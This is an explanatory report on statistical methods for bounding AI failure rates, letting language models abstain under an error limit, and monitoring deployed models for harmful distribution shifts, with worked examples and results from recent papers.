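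Arief and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the probability of failure without knowing a system's internal structure. They assume that if the system fails in one situation, it also fails in any more extreme one. For example, if a car brakes in time when the vehicle ahead slows sharply at a distance of 20 metres, it should also do so when that vehicle slows more gently or is further away. Each successful test rules out failure in all milder situations. They treat every situation not ruled out as a failure and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of this larger set. The estimate may be much too high, but it is not too low, apart from a controlled sampling error.

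Requests to a language model have no such order. A harmless-looking change of wording can raise the failure probability by a factor of 100,000, so a safe answer to one request does not rule out failure on a similar one.

Even a perfect bound for each evaluation query would not bound the failure rate in use. A random sample of 1,000 future queries could miss a kind of query that makes up 0.3% of them. If the model always fails on that kind, its overall failure rate is at least 0.3%. An upper bound below 0.3% for actual use would require more queries or a justified assumption about the kinds the sample missed. It would also require the mix of queries to stay the same after release, which Jones and colleagues assume throughout.

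### Confidence intervals in work from 2026

Jones and colleagues left uncertainty estimates for their forecasts to later work. Liu and colleagues partly fill this gap for estimates on a single prompt. They prove that with enough samples, their estimates follow a normal distribution around the true value, which is the usual basis for a confidence interval.

But "enough" may be a very large number. They tested a small story-writing model with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, using 14,336 samples per run. Over 40 runs, the estimates from one of the best versions of their method averaged within about 4% of the true rate, but their standard deviation was about 1.6 times that rate. Because estimates cannot be negative, a spread this wide means their distribution is far from normal, and an interval that assumed normality could be badly wrong. In this test, the method was only about twice as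 efficient as counting.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on a model's failure probability that is certain, given the judge's verdicts. They search for harmful answers to a fixed prompt and add up the exact probabilities that the model gives them. The true failure probability must be at least this sum, because any harmful answers they missed can only increase it. But for the upper bound, they still count failures and use the Clopper-Pearson method.

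In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, the lower bound on the failure rate was about six in 10 million and the upper bound was 4.9%, about 80,000 times higher. The upper bound was so high mainly because the researchers' small computing budget allowed only about 70 ordinary answers. In principle, they could instead subtract the total probability of the answers they had found harmless from 100%. But to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 this way, they would have to check harmless answers that together make up 99.99% of the model's output for that prompt.

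A lower bound can show that a model is too unsafe to use, but not that it is safe enough. If the lower bound for a prompt is above the limit, developers know that the model exceeds the limit on that prompt, even if they have not found most of its failures.

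## How can a model answer only when its error rate stays below a limit?

A model whose overall error rate is too high may still be accurate enough on some questions. If its developers can identify those questions in advance, the model can answer them and decline the rest. Statisticians call this selective prediction.

### Weighing an error against an abstention

Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, trace the classical rule for abstaining to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs C_error and an abstention costs C_abstain. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, giving it costs p · C_error on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when:

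p > C_abstain ÷ C_error

If passing a question to a person costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $100, the model should decline every question with an error probability above 5%, the ratio of the two costs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a score with a threshold τ that leads to the same rule, with 1 − τ as the ratio.

Chow's rule minimises the total cost but sets no limit on the error rate. It also requires the true error probability of each answer, and a model's stated confidence is not a reliable substitute. A limit on the error rate applies to the average across answers, so a model can give some riskier answers if others are safer. If a model gives equal numbers of answers with error probabilities of 1% and 9%, then 5% of its answers will be wrong, which meets a 5% limit. Chow's rule with a cost ratio of 5% would make the model decline every question with a 9% error probability.

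### The curve of selective risk against coverage

Developers who don't know the true error probabilities can still use a score that ranks answers from least to most uncertain. One common score for language models is semantic entropy. The developers have the model answer the same question ten times, for example, and group the answers that mean the same thing. If q is the share of answers in each group, the score is:

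−Σ q · ln q

Ten equivalent answers give a score of 0. Two groups of five give 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.3.

The developers can then set a threshold and have the model decline every question with a higher score. Each threshold gives one value for coverage (the share of questions answered) and one for selective risk (the error rate among those answers). Plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a model gets 18% of all questions wrong. If the scores were random, the curve would be flat at 18%. If every wrong answer scored higher than every correct one, the selective risk would be zero up to a coverage of 82% and then rise.

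Developers can also train the model to decline. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained this way with a threshold on the original model, at the same coverage. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, about 84% of the questions each method declined were ones the original model had answered wrongly. The trained model still made fewer errors, but only because the training had also improved its answers. A model trained purely for accuracy, with a threshold added afterwards, had a mean error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than models from three kinds of abstention training. The threshold is also easier to adjust to a new limit. When the researchers retrained one kind of model with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage barely changed.

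### Choosing the threshold from test data

To keep the error rate below a limit α, developers have to choose the threshold from a limited number of test questions. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure with a statistical guarantee:

1. Collect questions with known answers, drawn from the same kind of questions that the model will get in use. Have the model answer them, and record each answer's uncertainty score and whether it is right.
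2. Choose K candidate thresholds without looking at these results.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and compute an upper bound on the error rate.
4. Keep the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than α. If none passes, the model cannot meet the limit with this score and this much data.

The bounds need a correction because the developers choose among several of them. With 20 thresholds and 95% confidence in each bound, the chance that at least one bound is too low would be 64% if the bounds failed independently. To keep this chance at or below δ for K thresholds, the developers compute each bound with a failure probability of δ/K. The chance that any of the K bounds fails is then at most K · δ/K = δ.

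Here is an invented example with 1,000 test questions, a limit of 10% and an overall confidence of 95%. There are five thresholds, so each bound needs 99% confidence:

| Answers accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Clopper-Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| 600 | 40 | 6.7% | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| 800 | 76 | 9.5% | 12.2% | 14.9% |
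| 1,000 | 180 | 18.0% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

With Clopper-Pearson bounds, the developers can let the model answer about 60% of questions, compared with the 80% they would have chosen using the observed error rate. With Hoeffding bounds, no threshold passes. Hoeffding's formula adds √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)) to the observed rate, where n is the number of accepted answers. It is valid for any loss between 0 and 1, but the added amount is the same whether the model made many errors or few.

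Dong and Shinnou tried both bounds on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and TriviaQA, which has open trivia questions. They split the data at random into calibration and test halves 100 times and averaged the results:

| Model | Dataset | Error rate without abstaining | Limit | Coverage with Clopper-Pearson | Coverage with Hoeffding |
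|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | TriviaQA | 8.8% | 5% | 62% | No threshold passed |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CommonsenseQA | 16.8% | 5% | 66% | 45%, in 81 of 100 splits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 5% | 39% | No threshold passed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 10% | 61% | 55% |

The average error rate on the test halves was below the limit in all these cases. But for Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, a threshold passed at the 5% limit in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the accepted answers in those splits had an average error rate of 5.5%. This can happen because a threshold that rarely passes is most likely to pass when the calibration half happens to contain few errors. The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit, counting the runs where it returns none, so such thresholds can make up a larger share of those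 that pass.

The procedure used for the tables also differs slightly from the one in the proof. Dong and Shinnou left out the correction for several thresholds, reasoning that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold.

Developers can validly avoid the correction by testing the thresholds in order from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure, as Kotte (2026) does in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*. They would end up with a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold in the sequence passed its test, and the chance of this is at most δ. Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

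Kotte also uses a betting test, in which an imaginary gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets on each answer that the error rate is below the limit. At a 10% limit and the largest bet allowed, each right answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55. If the true error rate is at or above the limit, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 10 dollars is at most one in ten. Reaching 10 dollars is therefore evidence, at 90% confidence, that the error rate is below the limit. This takes about 48 right answers in a row, or more answers if any are wrong.

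Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, using up to six uncertainty scores and four limits of at most 20%. Of the 716 combinations, 51 passed with Hoeffding's bound and 80 passed with the betting test. None of these exceeded its limit on the test data in the main run. But 72 of the 80 came from 88 combinations in which the loss varied little, such as those for copying fields into a structured record, where the average loss was 3.3%. Almost no combinations passed on harder tasks. Self-consistency, which measures how often repeated answers agree, was the best score on seven of the eight datasets.

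### What conformal risk control bounds

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, is a related method with a different guarantee. (Kotte uses the name for the threshold tests above.) It applies to a loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. If R̂ is the average loss on n calibration cases and B is the largest possible loss, the developers choose the least cautious setting for which:

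(n · R̂ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This amounts to adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the calibration cases. If the real calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next case is at most the limit α.

For a model that can abstain, a natural loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. This loss never increases when the model declines more questions. But its average is the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is the selective risk multiplied by the coverage. A model that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong has a selective risk of 50% but an average loss of only 5%.

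To limit the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers, developers can instead assign a loss of 1 − α to each wrong answer, −α to each right answer and 0 to each abstention. The average loss is zero or less exactly when the selective risk is at most α. But abstaining now lowers the loss if the answer would have been wrong and raises it if the answer would have been right. Because more abstention can move the loss in either direction, the proof for a finite number of calibration cases doesn't apply.

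*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* offers a weaker guarantee, which holds only as the number of calibration cases approaches infinity. At a 15% error limit, the average error rates were 14.3% on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models answered 46.2% and 58.7% of the questions, respectively, 6 to 7 percentage points more than with a Hoeffding bound.

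A threshold chosen from finite data can let the error rate exceed the limit, as a counterexample in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows. An earlier rule by some of the same researchers chose the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one was at most the error limit, α, times the number of accepted answers. For an artificial distribution with 25 calibration cases and a limit of 20%, they calculated that the rule's true error rate was 20.8%.

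Their new method starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe. The margin η of this threshold is its coverage multiplied by the difference between the limit and its error rate. The final calibration data may then loosen the threshold by at most h accepted answers. With n calibration cases, a new question falls among these extra answers with a probability of at most h/(n + 1), and in the worst case all of them are wrong. The margin covers this worst case if, apart from a small correction:

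(1 − α) · h ≤ (n + 1) · η

Wang and colleagues tested this at a 20% error limit. Qwen2.5-32B answered 67% of CommonsenseQA questions with the starting threshold and 78% after loosening it, with an error rate of 7.8%. But this model could have answered practically every question with a 16% error rate, so it didn't need to abstain. When the researchers chose the loosest safe starting threshold instead of the one with the largest margin, coverage rose to almost 100%. On TriviaQA, the margins were much smaller, and Qwen2.5-7B answered only 0.4% of questions. A standard method that tests fixed thresholds kept more answers in 51 of 60 combinations of model, dataset and limit.

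That standard method also provides a high-probability guarantee, while the new one limits an average over possible calibration sets, as conformal risk control does. Suppose half of all calibration sets would lead to a threshold with a 1% error rate, and the other half to one with a 9% error rate and the same coverage. The average is 5%, which satisfies a 5% limit on the average. But developers normally have only one calibration set, so they would have a 50% chance of releasing a model with nearly twice the permitted error rate. A guarantee with 95% confidence would let the error rate exceed the limit for at most 5% of calibration sets.

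### The least a model has to decline

Developers can calculate the minimum abstention before choosing a score or a bound. Let μ be the model's average loss when it answers everything, α the limit, M the largest possible loss on one question and c the coverage. The answered questions contribute at most αc to the average loss, because the error rate among them must be within the limit. The declined questions contribute at most M(1 − c), even if the model would have got all of them as wrong as possible. Therefore:

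μ ≤ αc + M(1 − c)

Solving for the share of questions declined gives the formula that Kotte derives:

1 − c ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

Qwen2.5-72B had an average loss of 0.24 when extracting names from the news articles in CoNLL-2003. With a limit of 0.10 and M = 1, it must decline at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of inputs. Declining 14% would not be enough, because declined questions no longer count as answers. If a model gets 240 of 1,000 questions wrong and declines 140 of those 240, it still makes 100 errors in 860 answers, or 11.6%. It has to decline 156 to get down to 84 errors in 844 answers, which is just under 10%. The smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study, with 3 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.42 on the same task and must decline at least 35.6% of inputs.

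If M is below 1, a model must decline more questions, because each declined question removes less loss. With M = 0.5, the 72-billion-parameter model would have to decline at least 35% of questions.

The formula applies to every method of choosing which questions to decline, however much data the developers have. They can lower the minimum share of questions declined only by improving the model or relaxing the limit. A model reaches this minimum only if its worst answers account for enough of the total loss and the score picks out exactly those answers. In practice, models decline far more. In Dong and Shinnou's test on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of 8.8% and a limit of 5%, so the minimum was 4%, but the model declined 38% of questions when the Clopper-Pearson bound was used.

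### Why strict limits are a different problem

With μ = 0.24 and M = 1, lowering α from 10% to 0.01% raises the minimum abstention rate only from 15.6% to 24%. In principle, a model could meet the stricter limit by declining just the questions it would get wrong, but no available score identifies nearly all of them.

Semantic entropy is zero when a model repeats the same wrong answer every time, just as it is when the model repeats a right one. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied these confident errors in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, testing four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two sets of medical and biomedical questions. Many of Qwen3-4B's TriviaQA answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold on semantic entropy can separate them. On the biomedical questions, Ministral-8B could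 not get its error rate below 15% using entropy scores alone unless it declined almost every question.

Phillips and colleagues combined the entropy score with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values to predict whether its answer will be right. This generally gave fewer errors at the same coverage and brought error rates closer to their limits. But the probe needs labelled examples, and it didn't reliably help semantic entropy on the hardest dataset. The researchers chose thresholds using the observed error rate rather than an upper bound. When a model answered nothing, they used the error rate it would have had if it had answered everything, which may exaggerate how far the entropy scores missed the strictest limits.

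Even with an excellent score, developers need enough data to show that the limit holds. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 accepted answers without an error. If the model answers 60% of questions, the developers need 50,000 questions with reliable answer keys. Correcting for 20 candidate thresholds doubles the requirement to about 60,000 accepted answers, which developers can avoid by testing the thresholds in a fixed order. With Hoeffding's bound, they would need about 150 million accepted answers for a single threshold.

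The strictest limit in these experiments with language models was 5%, which is 500 times looser than one in 10,000. Kotte's largest dataset has 3,610 questions. Answering all of them correctly would show only that a model's error rate is below about 0.08%.

### An average can hide a group with many errors

All these guarantees apply to the average error rate over the questions the model answers. Suppose 95% of its answers go to a common group of users and have an error rate of 3%, while the other 5% go to a rare group and have an error rate of 40%. The overall rate is 4.85%, so the model meets a 5% limit.

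An average error rate can also hide one type of error. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy has an error rate of only 1%, but it misses every case. Kalan and colleagues therefore study programs that sort cases into two classes and must satisfy a separate limit for each class. Such a program learns two regions of inputs, one for patients who could be healthy and one for patients who could be ill. If the limits are 5% for healthy patients and 1% for ill ones, the first region must contain at least 95% of healthy patients and the second at least 99% of ill ones. The program abstains on patients who fall in both regions, and it is trained to make this overlap as small as possible.

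The program learns the regions from a sample, so it may exceed the limits slightly. Kalan and colleagues prove that the possible excess for each class shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training examples from that class. Halving the excess therefore takes about four times as many examples. They also describe a version that sometimes enlarges a region at random to include everyone. This version abstains more, but with high probability over the training data, it meets the limits on average over the random choices.

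The rare class also determines how much test data the developers need. To show by the rule of three that the program misses fewer than one in 1,000 ill patients, they must test it on 3,000 ill patients and find no misses. If they recruit patients without selecting for illness and 1% are ill, they must test about 300,000 people. Kalan and colleagues consider only two-class problems, not language models, whose errors are harder to divide into a few types.

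Separate limits for groups or types of error still limit average error rates, but over smaller populations. They don't bound the error probability of a particular answer because, unlike a satellite receiver's protection level, they aren't recalculated for each case.

### How often current models guess

Commercial language models already decline some questions without an external threshold. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures how often they do this when they don't know the answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined.

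The most capable models on the market differ widely in how often they guess. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The hallucination rate leaves out the right answers, so it differs from the selective risk. The selective risk can be estimated from the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Leaving partial answers aside, about 24% of the answers it gave were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. These questions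 are deliberately difficult, so error rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

In the net score, a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. By Chow's reasoning, a model therefore scores best by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold is far too low for many uses, because a wrong answer can do much more harm than a right answer does good. If the penalty for a wrong answer were ten times as large, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score would fall to about 13 and Claude Fable 5.1's to about −150.

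## What becomes of the bound when conditions change after release?

A threshold calibrated on test questions keeps its guarantee only while the questions the system receives resemble those in the test. The guarantee requires the two sets of questions to be exchangeable, which they no longer are once one kind of question becomes more common after release.

### A new mix of easy and hard questions

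Suppose a model may be wrong in at most 5% of its answers. With the threshold its developers chose, it answers 90% of easy questions and gets 2% of those answers wrong. It also answers half of the hard questions and gets 20% of those answers wrong. In the test, one question in ten was hard, but after release half of them are:

| | Test (10% hard) | Use (50% hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
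| Answers to easy questions | 8,100, with 162 errors | 4,500, with 90 errors |
| Answers to hard questions | 500, with 100 errors | 2,500, with 500 errors |
| Coverage | 86% | 70% |
| Selective risk | 3.0% | 8.4% |

The model performs as well on each kind of question as before, and it declines more questions overall, but its error rate has nearly tripled. The error rate exceeds the limit when more than about 26% of questions are hard. A larger test would not have prevented this, because it would only have measured the 3.0% error rate more precisely.

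Developers who know how the mix of cases has changed can correct for it. But *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) points out that such corrections assume only one thing has changed, and that this is often unrealistic. During an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common, but mutations and vaccines can also change its symptoms.

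They also tested whether a calibrated guarantee holds on altered images. Their image classifier returned a set of possible labels, calibrated to miss the right label in at most 10% of cases, with 95% confidence. They then added artificial fog at three levels. Only the thickest fog consistently raised the miss rate by more than 5 percentage points, their threshold for a significant increase. In another test, a network read handwritten digits that they had blurred, scribbled over or moved within the image. Moving the digit looks like the mildest change to a person, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the network's performance. Because the visible size of a change is a poor predictor of the damage, they recommend monitoring the errors instead of the inputs.

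### An alarm for a rising error rate

The monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose works as follows:

1. Before release, the developers use labelled test cases to calculate an upper bound U on the model's original error rate.
2. After release, they find out the right answer for some or all cases, possibly with a delay. With each new result, they update a lower bound L on the running error rate, which is the average error rate since release.
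3. The monitor raises an alarm when L exceeds U plus a tolerance.

If the running error rate never exceeds the original rate by more than the tolerance, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the developers choose. The loss must have a known maximum and the cases must be independent, but the distribution may change in any way. The developers can also replace U plus the tolerance with a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%.

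An ordinary confidence bound would not work in step 2, because its 90% or 95% confidence applies to a single check. If it is checked after every new case, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and over a long enough run a false alarm becomes practically certain. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated continuous checking of a bound that should fail in 10% of cases, the share of runs with a failure soon rose well above 10%. Splitting the 10% among the checks would keep the guarantee but make the bound very loose, so they use confidence sequences, whose bounds hold at all times simultaneously with the stated probability.

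The monitor can be slow to raise an alarm even when it works as intended. In one simulation, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate and the tolerance was 5 points, so the lower bound had to rise about 7.5 points above the original observed rate before the alarm went off.

The running average causes a further delay. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a model's error rate is 2% for its first 10,000 cases and 10% after that. The running average stays below 5% for another 6,000 cases, and during that time even a monitor with perfect information would raise no alarm. The delay is longer if the model worked well for longer before the change.

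### Monitoring with few labels

True labels are often expensive to obtain. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by having a second model label most cases and using a few true labels to correct its mistakes. Suppose the second model's labels give an error rate of 12% on a large unlabelled set. On a small labelled set, they give 10%, but the true labels give 13%. The second model's labels understate the error rate by 3 points on the small set, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 15%. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the second model is, but it is less precise when that model is bad.

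They used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step:

| Task | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Answering questions that become harder | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

In the second task, the monitored system was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that also accepts images. False alarms stayed below the target of 15%. The second model's labels shortened the delay before the alarm by 12% to 20%. Even so, at 16 cases per step, the language model handled about 3,500 questions between passing the limit and the alarm. A better second model helps somewhat, as the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

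### Monitoring under unknown shifts

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current error rate instead of the average since release. Their test uses an imaginary gambler, like the one in Kotte's test, but this gambler bets that the error rate is above the limit. After each case, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

1 + λ · (z − ε)

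Here z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, ε is the limit and λ is the stake. With a limit of 10% and a stake of 1, each right answer multiplies the money by 0.9 and each wrong one by 1.9. If the error rate never exceeds the limit, the chance that 1 dollar ever grows to 10 is again at most one in ten, so the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 10 dollars.

This takes longer the closer the error rate is to the limit. By calculation, a gambler who bets the best possible stake needs roughly 50 cases if the error rate is 20%, but about 1,100 if it is 12%. If the limit is 0.01% and the true rate is 0.02%, the gambler needs about 60,000 labelled cases, and the model makes about 12 errors on them.

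Timans and colleagues compared this test with an alarm that simply goes off when the observed error rate exceeds the limit. They used limits of 10% for both errors and false alarms, and tested many thresholds for each model. These are the average delays when both methods used only the 50 most recent steps, with one labelled case per step:

| Change | Delay of the betting test | Delay of the simple alarm | Thresholds at which the simple alarm gave too many false alarms |
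|---|---|---|---|
| A growing share of images of an unfamiliar kind | 349 steps | 77 steps | 71% |
| Changes in land use on satellite images | 239 steps | 101 steps | 6% |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | 394 steps | 146 steps | 9% |

The betting test gave no false alarms in 50 runs of each experiment, but it took two to five times as long. Each step in the satellite experiment represents a day, so the average delay there was about eight months. Using only recent data mattered most for the turbine, where the betting test took 1,416 steps when it used the whole history.

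The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately. If developers keep switching to whichever threshold has not yet set off an alarm, the guarantee does not cover the resulting sequence of choices.

### Monitoring models that adapt in use

Some models update their own parameters on new inputs while in use, without seeing the right answers. This often helps, but it can also ruin the model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor such models without any labels from use. They first choose a cut-off above which the model counts as uncertain, and recalibrate it after each update using 1,000 labelled cases from before release. For an error rate, their lower bound is approximately:

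error rate in use ≥ share of uncertain cases in use − share of cases before release that were uncertain but right

Suppose a model was uncertain but right in 8% of cases before release, and is uncertain in 30% of cases after release. Its error rate after release is at least 22%, provided that any increase in the share of uncertain but right cases is no larger than the share of cases where the model is confident but wrong. Checking this condition requires labeled cases from after release.

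With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a false-alarm limit of 20%, the monitor detected severe noise in photographs within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on unaltered photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. In another test, the researchers made a model adapt so quickly that it ended up assigning every image to the same class. The monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards, even though it relied on the failing model's own uncertainty.

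It was less reliable in other cases. For methods that adapt only a network's last layer, the bound was so loose that the alarm failed under severe noise, and the researchers had to replace uncertainty with another measure. For a model that did not adapt, the required condition failed throughout the test with severe noise. This may explain why a label-free monitor of this type raised no alarm in the image test by Zhang and colleagues, whose classifier did not adapt. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long for uses in which a late alarm does much more harm than a false one. Aircraft landing is one such use, since WAAS has only 6.2 seconds to warn the crew.

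### Two rules with opposite burdens of proof

These monitors and a protection level both compare a bound with a limit, but they use opposite ends of the confidence interval. The monitors stop a system only once the data show that it is bad, whereas a protection level also stops it when the data are inconclusive.

Suppose the observed error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 3.5%, and the limit is 3%. The monitor looks at the lower end. Since 0.5% is below 3%, nobody has shown that the system exceeds its limit, and it continues. The protection-level rule looks at the upper end. Since 3.5% is above 3%, nobody has shown that the system meets its limit, and it stops. The two rules agree only when the whole interval is on one side of the limit:

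| Confidence interval | Monitor | Protection-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% to 2.6% | Continues | Continues |
| 0.5% to 3.5% | Continues | Stops |
| 3.2% to 5.0% | Stops | Stops |
| 0% to 100% (no data) | Continues | Stops |

The last row matters most for safety. If labels stop arriving, the monitor lets the system run indefinitely, while the protection-level rule stops it immediately.

An interval from 0.5% to 3.5% is roughly what 335 labelled cases would give. If the observed rate stays at 2%, the upper end falls below 3% after about 750 cases, and the protection-level rule lets the system operate. Stopping it before then was unnecessary if the true rate is also 2%. If the true rate is 4%, the monitor typically needs about 1,500 cases before the lower end rises above 3%, and the system exceeds its limit the whole time. (These figures are for a single check. A bound that stays valid under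 repeated checking needs more cases.)

A limit on false alarms protects the operator from unnecessary stops, which in navigation is a continuity requirement, but it doesn't limit the integrity risk. Timans and colleagues prove that their test will eventually detect an error rate that stays above the tolerated level, but they give only an approximate formula for the delay.

They also describe a reversed test, in which the gambler bets that the error rate is below the limit and a threshold counts as safe only after the gambler has won. This has the same burden of proof as a protection level. But it is valid only if the distribution never changes, because evidence from last month does not show that the system is safe today. A satellite receiver avoids this problem by recalculating its bound from current measurements. A model's developers could try to do the same with recent labelled cases. For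 a limit of 3%, they would need about 100 recent cases without an error, which may be feasible. For a limit of 0.01%, they would need about 30,000, and conditions could change again while they collected them.

### Declining unfamiliar inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove that, under certain conditions, a model can keep its error rate low on any new inputs if it is allowed to decline some of them. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and a batch of new inputs without labels. The new inputs can come from anywhere, and an adversary may even have chosen them.

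The algorithm has to see the new inputs before it decides which ones to decline. Otherwise a spammer who found one forbidden image that a filter misses could send it a million times, and the filter would be wrong every time. With the whole batch available, the algorithm, called Rejectron, does the following:

1. It trains a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It searches for a rival classifier that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
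3. It declines all inputs on which the two disagree, and searches for another rival among the rest.
4. It stops when no rival disagrees on more than a small share ε of the batch.

The proof assumes that the right answers follow some rule that the search covers. This true rule agrees with every training example. If the classifier were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would be a rival, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm also never declines a training example, so it will probably decline few future inputs of the same kind.

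With n training examples and n new inputs, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. At most 2ε of further inputs from the new source get a wrong answer, and the algorithm declines at most ε of inputs from the original source, where:

ε = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifiers are. It is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible combination.

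As in conformal risk control, the error limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so the selective risk can be much higher.

The number of new inputs the algorithm declines depends on how much they differ from the training inputs. If no input has become more than five times as common, as with the hard questions in the first example, it declines at most a fraction 5ε of them. If the new inputs are of a kind that never appeared in training, it may decline them all. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a variant of the algorithm on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It mostly declined the capitals and was highly accurate on the rest.

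### Certifying the new data or refusing it

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that accept or refuse the new data as a whole, which is closer to withdrawal than to abstention. The algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled new data, and has to satisfy two conditions, each with probability 1 − δ:

- **Soundness:** if it accepts, its classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε.
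- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Soundness requires the algorithm to refuse whenever it cannot certify a low error rate, which is the same burden of proof that a protection level sets. Completeness prevents the algorithm from satisfying soundness by always refusing, but still allows it to refuse any data whose distribution has changed, even if the change is harmless.

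One method compares moments, which are averages of the inputs and of products of up to k inputs. If the moments of the new data differ too much from those of the training distribution, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. This works for rules that such polynomials approximate closely enough from above and below. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough moments match, its average is nearly the same on the old and new data. A polynomial that is close to the right answers in training is then also close to them on the new data.

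For linear rules through the origin, the algorithm uses a simpler idea. Several rules may fit the training data almost equally well, but they disagree only on inputs near the boundary between the two answers. The algorithm accepts if few of the new inputs are near that boundary.

### How far the theory is from large models

Both approaches have so far been proved practical only for systems much simpler than a language model. For a linear rule with nine input features, which has a VC dimension of 10, Rejectron's formula requires about 1.9 million labelled examples and as many new inputs to limit errors to 5% with 95% confidence. For a VC dimension of one billion, it requires about 440 trillion of each. A better algorithm could not entirely remove this problem, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of rules the number of labelled examples must grow in proportion to d/ε².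 Rejectron also needs a program that always finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, and training a neural network does not guarantee this.

Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for linear rules, combinations of a few linear rules and small decision trees, but the algorithms require training inputs with a simple known distribution, such as a normal distribution. They prove that for some broader classes, the running time must grow exponentially with the number of input features. Comparing moments also quickly becomes impractical. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so comparing just the averages and the products of pairs would involve about 11 billion moments.

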